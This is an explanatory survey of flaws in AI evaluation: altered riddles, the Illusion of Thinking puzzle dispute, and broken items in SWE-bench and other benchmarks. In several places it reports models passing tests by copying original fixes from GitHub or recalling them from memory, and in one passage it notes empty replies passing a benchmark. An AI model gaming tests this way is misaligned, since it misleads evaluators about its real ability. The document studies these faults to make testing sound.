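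Yan and colleagues then told the models that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and that they should follow the literal wording. If the models had been correcting what they took to be mistakes in the problems, this should have removed most of the loss. The instruction raised scores on the altered problems by only about 5 points on average, or a tenth of the loss, though o1 gained 11 points. It also made some models too literal, and Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems fell from 82% to 44%.

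A similar promise in ReasoningTrap raised Qwen3-32B's score on the altered AIME problems from 30% to between 36% and 43%, depending on the wording. These results suggest that models' attempts to correct supposed slips explain only a small part of the failures. But a model that overrules other conditions can overrule the promise too, so the results are not conclusive. One altered puzzle in ReasoningTrap explicitly stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, and the model treated that statement as a typing error.

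RoR-Bench also has an example of how translation can spoil an altered puzzle. Two cars start 300 km apart, and the question is when they will meet. In the altered Chinese version they drive away from each other, so they never meet. The English translation says they travel "in the opposite directions", which could also mean towards each other. Yan and colleagues report that o1 fails the English version as well, but its answer may be a reasonable one to that wording.

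Correcting a question makes most sense when the literal wording is incoherent and the intended wording is obvious. The trolley puzzle is coherent as written, and people rarely type "dead" by accident. When the wording is doubtful, a model can answer the question as written and also mention the famous version. This helps whether the user made a mistake or meant the change, but the response gets no credit on a test that accepts only one answer.

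### The Moses illusion

People overlook changed words too. In 1981 the psychologists Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most answered "two", although they knew that the man in the story was Noah. This mistake depends on the two names being similar and largely disappears if the question is about Nixon.

These people might have noticed the wrong name and politely answered the question the experimenter seemed to mean. Reder and Kusbit tested this in 1991 by telling some participants to ignore wrong words and others to report them. If people had been noticing the errors, the second group should have found them easy to report, but they still often missed them. The usual explanation is that people check a question only loosely against what they know, and Moses is similar enough to Noah that they don't notice the switch.

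The comparison partly defends the models. Falling for the Moses illusion doesn't show that someone doesn't know who built the Ark, and likewise a stock answer to the trolley puzzle doesn't show that a model thinks dead people can be saved. But people who fall for the illusion have still failed to check the question. Their mistake is less harmful than a stock answer to the trolley puzzle, because "two" is the answer the questioner would have wanted if "Moses" had been a slip.

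### Riddles with the trick removed

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of models with people. It took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that a literal answer would be correct. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is possible simply because Monday is the day after Sunday.

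Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times, giving one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation each time. No model used extended reasoning. Fascendini and colleagues also tested 100 adults, who each answered three real riddles and three altered ones on paper, with no time limit. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
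| Average of nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |

Models did worse on riddles altered to remove the trick, while people did better on them. In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models treated the riddle as if it had a trick.

Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only one answer to each question, or one kind of answer where many things would fit. When they read the replies, they found other answers that also worked. For instance, the cowboy could have arrived at midnight and left later that Sunday. They therefore scored every reply both strictly and more permissively, and the table shows the permissive scores. Strict scoring lowered people's results to 36.7% on real riddles and 77.4% on altered ones. The models still did better on the real riddles and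 people on the altered ones, so the late change in scoring did not create the main result.

The permissive scoring still misses at least one valid answer. In another altered riddle, two fathers and two sons catch four fish, and one father says they have enough for one each. The answer key gives the number of people as four. A grandfather, father and son would also have enough, with one fish left over, but a model that answered three would be marked wrong.

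To see whether the models had memorised the riddles, the researchers gave them the first 40% of each original and asked them to continue it word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, and Qwen3.5 reproduced 3%. An increase of one standard deviation in a model's recall of a riddle was associated with 43% higher odds of solving the original and 24% lower odds of solving the altered version.

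This is good evidence that memorization of the originals contributed to the stock answers. Memorization also makes the models' 84.9% on real riddles hard to compare with people's 50.5%, because the researchers excluded people's answers to riddles they already knew. But memorizing a riddle does not always lead a model to give the old answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorized as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still got 86% of the altered versions right.

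The altered riddles are also worded misleadingly, since many end by asking how something ordinary is possible, which people rarely ask unless there is a catch. People saw the same wording and mostly answered literally, so the wording alone does not explain the models' errors. However, each person answered a mixture of six real and altered riddles and could learn that some had no trick, whereas the models received each question separately. Testers could make the comparison fairer by giving each person only one riddle or by giving the models the same mixture.

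### Newer models and longer reasoning

No model in that study used extended reasoning, so its results do not show how reasoning models would have done. Evidence from other studies is mixed on whether reasoning helps. In Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' experiments, the reasoning model o3 solved 48 altered puzzles that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved three that o3 missed. The two models differ in other ways, so reasoning may not explain the whole gain. In ReasoningTrap, Qwen3-32B's score on the altered puzzles fell by almost half when the model reasoned.

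*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) also compared the same models with reasoning on and off, in a test of following explicit instructions. Reasoning lowered the scores of five Qwen3 models by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points and slightly raised the scores of three of the four Hunyuan models. Although these average changes were small, 10% to 20% of prompts had a different result with reasoning on for the Qwen3 models, some going from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. Some of these changes may be due to chance, but they suggest that reasoning can help a model keep one condition and lose another.

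*BrainBench* (2026), a set of trick questions, shows that progress has been uneven. On questions with a false premise, which resemble the Moses illusion, GPT-4o mini scored 7% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100%. With reasoning on, Claude Opus also scored 87% on questions that invite a default assumption, compared with 7% for GPT-4o mini. But on questions about negation and exceptions, GPT-5.4 with reasoning had the lowest score of all the models, 47%, and GPT-4o mini had the highest, 73%. These models date from early 2026 or before and have since been replaced by stronger ones.

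Longer reasoning gives testers more text to inspect, but the text may not show how the model reached its answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested this by removing one step at a time from models' written reasoning. On one medical question, Claude Opus wrote two steps and GPT-5.4 wrote five, and removing any single step did not change either model's answer. The steps may have overlapped, so that the remaining ones were enough, or the answer may not have depended on the written steps. In that case, a model could restate an altered condition correctly, and be counted as having registered it, although the condition never affected its answer.

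## Impossible and overlong puzzles in the Illusion of Thinking dispute

In June 2025, a team at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that reasoning models fail completely once a problem is complex enough. Some of the puzzles in its test had no right answer, and others had answers too long for the models to write out. Critics soon replied that the test had caused the failures, and they were right about some of the puzzles but not all of them.

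### Four puzzles that grow

Shojaee and colleagues wanted problems they could make harder without changing the rules, so they chose four puzzles that come in any size N.

- In the Tower of Hanoi, N discs are stacked on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver moves them to the third peg one at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2^N − 1 moves.
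- In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue checkers stand in a row with a gap between the colours. They have to change sides by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour, which takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of N blocks by moving only the top block of a stack.

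The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, each with a limit of 64,000 tokens per reply, and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and had to list every move. A program then simulated the moves in order. Any illegal move failed the attempt, but a solution could be longer than necessary and still pass.

Accuracy fell to zero in all four puzzles as they grew. Reasoning models could solve larger puzzles than similar models that did not reason, but they had no advantage on the smallest ones. Near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be facing "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

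In the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The Decoder reports that Lawsen later described the piece as a joke full of errors. By then, according to Sukhareva's *On Illusion of Thinking*, people were sharing it as a complete refutation. Although the reply was partly a joke, at least one of its objections was serious and correct.

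### A boat that is too small

The boat in River Crossing had two seats when there were two or three pairs of people and three seats when there were more. Lawsen pointed out that with three seats, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs.

Six pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people. When there are agents on both banks, every actor must be with their own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs. The first trip that brings agents to the far bank can bring at most three, which makes at most three pairs there. Unless all the agents return, which undoes the progress, a complete pair must then row back, leaving at most two pairs on the far bank. From then on, the boat can take only one pair over at a time and must bring one back. The only way out is to take all the remaining agents across in one trip. The boat has room for the three agents who remain when there are five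 pairs, but not for the four who remain when there are six.

Every system gets an unsolvable item wrong, so a wrong mark gives no information about the skill being tested. Such an item can be useful if the scorer gives credit for recognising that it has no solution, but the Apple team's program accepted only a list of moves that got everybody across the river.

Lawsen goes further and says that models scored zero even when they correctly recognised that the puzzles were impossible. He gives no examples, and a model that calls every hard puzzle impossible would be right about six pairs without having worked it out. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, gave OpenAI's o4-mini solvable versions, such as five pairs with three seats. The model failed to solve them and in some cases confidently declared them "logically impossible".

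In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs. The reported collapse in accuracy did not depend on them, because it had already occurred at three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake on that puzzle as early as the fourth move.

They also print some of the model's reasoning about the puzzle with two pairs. The model wrote that the rule was unclear, restated it correctly, and then misapplied it several times, for instance by ruling out an actor rowing back to a bank where both agents were waiting. Its final answer broke the rule on the third move. The prompt's worked example was a correct solution to this same case, so a lack of information about the task is a poor explanation for the error. This is a single transcript, but it shows a failure that the unsolvable puzzles do not explain.

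Not all reasoning models failed in this way, however. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable versions. The model had little trouble with two or three pairs and two seats, and it reliably solved puzzles with four seats and up to 100 pairs. It did worst with five pairs and three seats.

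The result for 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds. With four seats, one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over, one pair at a time. This takes 197 crossings, but they all follow the same pattern. Five pairs with three seats need far fewer crossings, but the solver has to find the one way out of the loop described above. So the re-run refutes the claim that reasoning models cannot do River Crossing, and it also shows that the number of pairs is a bad measure of the puzzle's difficulty.

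### How long a full answer is

Lawsen's objection to the Tower of Hanoi was that models had no room to write the solution. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one. He estimates that a move takes about 10 tokens in the required format, which gives these lengths:

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list | Share of the 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
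| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

A model that knew every move would still fail Tower of Hanoi puzzles with 13 or more discs, so these sizes are as uninformative as the river-crossing puzzle with six pairs and a three-seat boat. Shojaee and colleagues also dropped these sizes in the revision.

But most models had collapsed before nine discs, when the list of moves takes up only a few percent of the token limit. Khan and colleagues say that the limit takes effect at around 13 discs, and wrongly claim that this matches the reported failures. They add that the models spent 10,000 to 20,000 tokens on reasoning, but a list for eight or ten discs would still have fitted easily. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit.

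An earlier draft of his comment had a better-fitting explanation. The prompt told models to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a possible solution in their reasoning. Lawsen took this to mean writing out the list so far at every step, so that a solution of M moves would need about

10 × (1 + 2 + … + M) = 5M(M + 1) tokens

That comes to about 20,000 tokens for six discs and 81,000 for seven, so models would have run out of tokens at almost exactly the puzzle size where they began to fail. Readers then pointed out that on large puzzles, models go straight to the final list instead. Lawsen withdrew the argument, though he still finds the instruction ambiguous.

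Neither the output limit nor unsolvable puzzles can explain the results for Checker Jumping, where models failed puzzles with solutions on the order of ten moves. Blocks World had a different fault, because the prompt asked for the minimum number of moves but the scorer accepted any valid solution. As Lawsen notes, a reasonably short solution is easy to find, but no fast method is known for finding the shortest. A model that followed the prompt may therefore have worked on a much harder problem than the one it was scored on. It is unknown how much this lowered the scores.

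### Giving up or getting it wrong

Lawsen then argued that models had chosen to stop. In one informal replication, a model solving the Tower of Hanoi wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long. The scorer would mark this the same as an answer from a model that could not solve the puzzle. Dubach's *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike* quotes the engineer Sean Goedecke, who also saw models in his own tests decide early on that hundreds of steps were too many and look for a shortcut.

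Refusal would also explain why the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles grew. The Apple team interpreted this decline as a limit on how far reasoning can scale, but it is at least as consistent with refusal.

The wrong moves are evidence against the idea that models merely stopped, since a correct list that breaks off early contains none. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came at around move 50 of 255, and with ten discs at around move 100 of 1,023. For the NeurIPS conference version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues also report that they analysed only replies in the requested format, which should exclude those that just described the method. The prompt had explicitly required the complete list, so a model that could have written it but didn't failed to follow an instruction, though that is weak evidence about its ability to plan.

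Models may also have made mistakes while attempting the puzzles. If each move is right with probability p, the chance of getting m moves right in a row is p^m. Khan and colleagues calculate that a model with 99.99% accuracy per move would finish a 13-disc puzzle only 44% of the time. They fairly criticize the Apple team for never comparing its results with such a baseline.

An eight-disc solution consists of two seven-disc solutions with one move between them, so if the chance of error per move stays the same, accuracy at eight discs should be roughly the square of accuracy at seven. Futurism's *Puzzled by Puzzles* gives the models' accuracy as under 80% at seven discs and almost nothing at eight. If the first figure was close to 80%, the second should have been around 60%, so the collapse was probably steeper than a constant error rate would produce. Random variation in word choice doesn't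 explain it either. When Shojaee and colleagues removed that randomness, DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse, failing at eight discs, where it had previously solved 18.2%.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the length explanation directly. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position, asked for only the next few moves, and started the next request from the resulting position. Each answer was short, so its length was unlikely to make the model stop early. The model still failed consistently on puzzles with about eight or more discs. When two copies of the model took turns instead, they struggled with four or more discs, often moving discs back and forth legally without getting closer to the goal.

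The step-by-step version isn't a perfect control, because one mistake in any request still ruined the attempt. The model also had to work out its next moves from the middle of the puzzle, which may be harder than continuing its own list. But its results, together with the early wrong moves, are good evidence that these models really were unreliable at carrying out a few hundred dependent steps.

### Programs and tools

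Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. This shows that they had learned the method. But writing a well-known program is arguably a different task from carrying out its steps. The Apple team had already put the method in the prompt, and the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of discs.

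That experiment undermines Lawsen's conclusion that the failures were only about the length of the answer, since knowing the method did not help even at sizes where the answer fitted easily. It also undermines the original paper's broadest conclusion. A model that has the right method but loses its place after 50 moves has a problem with exact execution, which doesn't show a general inability to reason. The paper's narrower claim, that models have trouble with exact execution, still stands.

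Khan and colleagues attribute the whole result to the models' lack of tools. With access to Python, the models no longer had to keep track of every crossing in text. o4-mini then solved River Crossing for five pairs and three seats, which it had failed without tools. It also solved 20 pairs with four seats, after it found through a simulation that its first plan was wrong. GPT-4o solved the smaller versions with Python, but for 20 pairs it ran a faulty plan and did not detect the error.

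Marcus answers in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that the test was meant to show how models explore solutions unaided, and that needing code to solve such puzzles is itself a weakness. The researcher Lawrence Chan, quoted by The Decoder, asks why anyone should judge a language model alone when even ordinary chatbots come with a code interpreter. Each is right about a different ability. The Apple results are evidence about what a model can keep track of in text, but poor evidence about what an agent built on the same model can do.

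All the models in this dispute date from mid-2025 or earlier, and results were already changing from one model to the next, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's success with three pairs shows. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the eight-disc limit found in that generation does not show a limit on AI in general. Researchers still use the puzzles but put less weight on size alone. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) argues that how well a model can learn a puzzle depends on the number of available actions and how local each move's effect is, as well as on how fast the solution grows.

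## Underspecified and broken benchmark items

A benchmark item is broken if a correct solution can fail or an incorrect one can pass. Most broken items are harder to recognise than the river-crossing puzzle, where a few lines of reasoning prove that six pairs cannot cross in a three-seat boat. On a programming test, an auditor usually has to compare the instruction, the code and the scorer closely to find one. Since 2024 several groups have done this for the best-known coding benchmarks, and they found so many broken items that scores near the top became hard to interpret.

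### From a bug report to a test item

SWE-bench (software engineering benchmark) came out in 2023 and takes its items from 12 open-source projects written in the programming language Python. Users of these projects report faults or request features in public notes called issues. A developer then proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, which usually includes tests, short programs that run the code and check that the result is what the developer expects. The issue, the old code, the fix and the tests all stay on GitHub, the website that hosts the projects, so a benchmark maker can collect them automatically.

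OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how an item in the benchmark works. The model receives the text of an issue and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code without seeing the tests used to grade it. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Others pass both before and after, and check that the model hasn't broken anything else. The model gets the mark only if every test passes.

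This method pairs the issue and the tests as a question and its answer key, but people wrote the issue for colleagues, who could ask about anything unclear, and wrote the tests to check one particular fix.

### Four kinds of fault

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* sorts the faults found in a later benchmark into overly strict tests, underspecified prompts, low-coverage tests and misleading prompts.

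Overly strict tests require code details that the prompt does not mention. One SWE-bench item comes from pylint, a set of tools for checking Python programs. The task in the issue is to make a diagram tool read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who fixed this put part of the solution in a new function named get_annotation, and the tests import that function by name, although the name does not appear in the issue. If a model solves the problem with a differently named function, or without a new function, the import fails and none of the tests in that file run.

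Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the tests enforce. One item, from the mathematics library sympy, involves nthroot_mod, a function that solves xⁿ ≡ a (mod p) for x. The prompt describes a single bug, that the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. But the original developer's pull request fixed three issues, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI reports that models often fixed the described bug and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

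Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, gives an example from the forum software NodeBB. The task is to let people register with an invitation but no email address, but the tests always supply one. A model could apparently leave the old email requirement in place and still pass.

A misleading prompt points the model towards behaviour that the tests reject. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an item from the OpenLibrary project in which the prompt asks for a single space but the hidden test expects two, so a model that follows the instruction exactly will fail.

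Sometimes the tests are wrong even though the prompt is correct. The same independent audit found an item whose tests preserve an old bug. They require the program to answer "false" when asked whether 3 is absent from the list 5, 3.14159 and 4.

### What a programmer could work out

When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, the successor to SWE-bench, it distinguished true underspecification from reasonable ambiguity, which a programmer can often resolve by studying nearby code and the project's conventions. It did not count reasonable ambiguity as a fault. To apply the distinction, it gave its reviewing agents access to each project's code so they could look for the missing information.

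Suppose an issue asks for a new setting but doesn't specify what should happen when somebody enters a negative number, and every other setting in the same file responds with the same error message. If a model invents a different response, its failure is fair evidence about its skill, because programming includes finding such conventions in the existing code. The name get_annotation is different. OpenAI allows that some models might guess it, but a correct fix doesn't need a function of that name. A model that fails for lack of the name could have used it, but had no way to know it was required.

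Many omissions fall between these two. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes an item about listing the applications installed on a Mac. If an application's name was unreadable, the model was supposed to use the name of its folder. Some systems therefore reported "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample". Dan and colleagues counted the omission as a fault because "Sample.app" follows from a reasonable reading of the instruction, though one could argue that a programmer who knows Macs would drop the ending. After they added a few words about removing the extension, all five systems they compared solved the item, which no system had solved before. This is good evidence that the systems had failed because of the missing words and not because the programming was too hard.

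### A ceiling at 83.6%

OpenAI first tried to remove such items in 2024. It had software developers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three people judging each one. They flagged 38.3% for underspecified descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions, according to *Multi-step SWE* (2026). OpenAI kept 500 problems and published them as SWE-bench Verified.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later estimated that only 5% to 10% of the 500 items were still faulty. One of its reasons was that each project's maintainers had accepted all the original fixes. Their acceptance is good evidence that those fixes work, but it does not show that a different working fix would pass the tests.

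By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, only six points higher than six months before. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the items, OpenAI audited 138 items that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each item independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found material faults in 59.4% of the items: 35.5% had overly strict tests, 18.8% had tests for features the task description did not mention, and 5.1% had other problems.

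As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, 59.4% of 138 is about 82 items, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. A model that failed all of these and solved everything else would score

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%

If the model with the record score had failed all 82 faulty items, it would have solved about 97% of the sound ones (80.9 ÷ 83.6), and the faulty items would account for 82 of its roughly 95 failures. On this reading, progress had slowed because the models were running out of fair items to solve.

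However, 83.6% is not a strict upper limit, because models passed some faulty items. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called edit_only that the prompt doesn't explicitly specify. While working on it, GPT-5.2 wrote that such a parameter had perhaps been added around version 4.1. That detail comes from Django's release history, so the model had apparently memorized the parameter.

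OpenAI quotes this reasoning for only one of the 31 items, so lucky guesses may explain some of the others. But it found that every model it probed could reproduce parts of some items from memory. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one item's description and exact fix when given only the item's identification number.

Remembered fixes make the top scores ambiguous. The record holder's 80.9% means that it solved about 97% of the sound items if it passed none of the 82 faulty ones, but only about 89% if it passed 31 of them. Remembered fixes also distort comparisons, because a model that has seen the original fix can pass an underspecified item that an equally skilled model that hasn't seen it will probably fail. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

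### Why models passed broken items

SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public items from 11 projects, and many of them need changes to several files. Its makers added a written list of requirements to each issue to avoid unstated demands. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation of it.

An automated filter checked the prompts, the tests and models' attempts and flagged 286 items, which OpenAI then had reviewed in two ways. AI agents investigated each item several times and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each item and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark.

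A score of 80.3% means that the model solved 587 items. If 200 were broken, only 531 were sound, so even a model that solved every sound item must also have passed at least

587 − 531 = 56 broken items

With the engineers' count of 249, the minimum is 105. Any sound item that the model failed would raise these numbers further.

Low-coverage tests explain some of these passes, because they let incomplete solutions through. But the agent review found low coverage in only 4.1% of the benchmark, about 30 items, so at least 26 of the 56 must have had some other fault. Low coverage was the engineers' most common complaint about 69 items, or 9.4% of the benchmark, so at least 36 of the 105 must have had a different main fault.

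A model can pass an overly strict test if it happens to choose the name or layout that the test expects, and it could also look up the answer. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the original fix word for word from GitHub on 351 of the items it solved. When they blocked access to GitHub, it solved only 237 of those. So a benchmark with many unfairly hard items can still give a score that is too high.

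### Independent audits of SWE-Bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* appeared the day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, five months before OpenAI's own audit. It used Claude to examine 100 randomly chosen items and found that the most common fault was leniency, with many tests barely checking the feature that the model was supposed to add. The lists of requirements also introduced a new problem, as they often described the original fix in far more detail than the tests needed. A commenter who had audited the whole set estimated that 15% to 24% of the items were unsolvable.

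The company Datacurve, whose DeepSWE benchmark competes with SWE-Bench Pro, drew 30 items at random from each. It ran ten model configurations on them and had a language model judge whether each solution worked. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that SWE-Bench Pro's scorer had rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. The corresponding rates for DeepSWE were 1.1% and 0.3%.

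If s is the share of items that a model truly solves, Datacurve's rates for SWE-Bench Pro imply a score of

0.76 s + 0.085 (1 − s)

A model that solves 90% would score about 69%, and one that solves 50% would score about 42%, so a real gap of 40 points would shrink to 27. But a perfect model would score only 76%, and a real model has scored 80.3%, so the rates cannot hold for that model on the whole benchmark. Thirty items is a small sample, and the top model may have passed some items by copying or remembering the fix.

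Some DeepSWE prompts are also unclear. *TestJack* (2026) classes 29 of its 113 items as underspecified, meaning that the prompt omits a requirement that the reference solution meets and most passing attempts skip. These items are not necessarily broken. In two that the paper examines closely, the official tests accept either reading of the prompt, so the ambiguity does not lower the model's score.

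Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI repaired SWE-Bench Pro. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the flagged items. Each revised instruction had to state every behaviour the tests checked, without describing how the original developer had programmed it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the old instruction nor the fix, then wrote a solution from the revised text. The team kept the revision only if that solution passed the hidden tests. They usually discarded items whose tests were faulty.

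They repaired 391 items and discarded 89, which together make up 66% of the benchmark. This is more than twice OpenAI's 30%, but 223 of the repairs changed only the files that control the scoring. For example, the old scorer sometimes ran tests for the entire project and ran out of memory. It also could not score a solution if the model had correctly updated a sample file that the hidden tests needed to change too. That fault spoiled 44 runs by two models.

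Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 items that remain. It is newer than the model that scored 80.3%, so the repairs do not explain the whole difference. Better evidence of their effect comes from 27 items with repaired instructions. Every system had failed 18 of them before the repair, and all the frontier systems can now solve 15.

### Errors in mathematics and science benchmarks

Benchmarks with short written answers have fewer parts that can be faulty, but auditors have found many faults in them too. MMLU is a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects. For MMLU-Redux, experts checked a sample of its questions by hand and estimated that 6.5% contained errors. The error rate varied widely by subject. In virology, 57% of the checked questions had an error, so a model's score in that subject was a poor measure of its knowledge of viruses.

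GSM8K-Platinum is a corrected version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its makers ran several strong models on the original, inspected every problem where any model's answer differed from the answer key, then removed ambiguous problems and corrected wrong answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B each made 45 errors on the original, but on the corrected version Claude made 2 and Llama made 17. The faulty problems had lowered both models' scores and hidden most of the difference between them.

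Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 very difficult questions written by specialists. Experts compared its text-only chemistry and biology answers with the scientific literature and found published evidence that directly conflicted with about 29% of them. Some of those answers may still be right, since published papers can disagree. A later revision of the whole exam confirmed 668 items, corrected 1,143 and left 689 uncertain. Eight models scored an average of 7 to 10 points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on items whose original question or answer was wrong.

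Estimates of a benchmark's error rate can change greatly, as they did for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of unpublished and extremely hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI put the error rate at about 1 in 20 after second reviews of a random sample. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists a still higher final count, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, or 42% of the original 350.

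Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model's score rose after the revision, but the order of the models stayed much the same. The size of the rise is less certain. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a consulting firm, reports that GPT-5.5 went from about 35% to 72.5% on the hardest tier and attributes most of this to the corrections. Epoch AI corrected 12 of that tier's 50 problems and removed 7. Even if GPT-5.5 had failed all 19 before the revision and solved all 12 corrected ones after it, the revision alone would have raised its score only to about 69%. The corrections could therefore explain most of the increase, but apparently not all of it. Chance or different test settings may account for the rest.

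Corrections can also lower scores. Zhu and colleagues, who reported the empty replies that passed τ-bench, used faults of this kind to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of questions for people who build tests for agents. They applied it to CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in web applications, and reduced the overestimate of the agents' performance by 33%.

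### Which items auditors read

Auditors who read only failed items will find the faults that lower scores and miss most of those that raise them. OpenAI chose the 138 SWE-bench items it audited because o3 often failed them. The other 362 probably have few tests that reject every reasonable solution, because o3 passed them consistently. But o3 might have passed some of them because the tests were too weak, and the auditors would have missed those faults.

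Repairing only broken items that a model fails can turn a score that is too low into one that is too high. In a benchmark of 100 items, 80 might be sound, 10 might reject every solution and 10 might accept every solution. A model that can solve 80% of each group should score 80, but it scores 64 + 0 + 10 = 74. Repairing only the ten items that reject everything raises its score to 64 + 8 + 10 = 82.

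*CodeAssay* (2026) found errors in both directions when it audited its benchmark items and regraded 1,890 stored programs. The verdict changed for 170 programs (9%), with 83 going from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass. Because the changes nearly cancelled out, the overall pass rate moved by only 0.2 percentage points.

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) inspected successes as well as failures on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' code. They found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as a result that an agent could read from an existing file. They argue that these faults were hard to see earlier because weaker agents did not get far enough to encounter them.

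Auditors can miss faults if they read benchmark items without also examining attempts to solve them. During the repair of SWE-Bench Pro, one audit compared instructions with tests and flagged 161 items, while another examined failed runs and flagged 54. Only 15 items were on both lists. Some faults showed up only when a capable model wrote a reasonable solution and the tests rejected it.

### Disagreement and self-interest

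In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers and the agent review disagreed more about the kind of fault in a flagged item than about whether there was one. The engineers agreed with the agent review's category of fault in 74% of cases, and were more likely than the agent review to assign several faults to one item. "Not broken" was never the engineers' most common verdict on a flagged item.

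Dan and colleagues' engineers were more sceptical of their automated audits and rejected the complaints about 45 of the 200 flagged items. In 26 of those 45, the audit had wrongly flagged the instruction as giving away the solution.

AI auditors also differ from each other, so a fault count from a single auditor is a rough estimate. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) tested two of them on faults that people had already confirmed. On a benchmark of scientific programming with 12 known faults, Claude Code fully identified 83% and Codex 58%. On a biology benchmark with 24 known faults, Codex fully identified 83% and Claude Code 58%.

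Auditors may also have a stake in the result. OpenAI sells coding models, and each fault it found in the 138 items made a failure by its own model look less serious. Datacurve had a competing benchmark to promote. The choice of benchmark can also affect a company's ranking. The Decoder reports that when the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. The firm made the change because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

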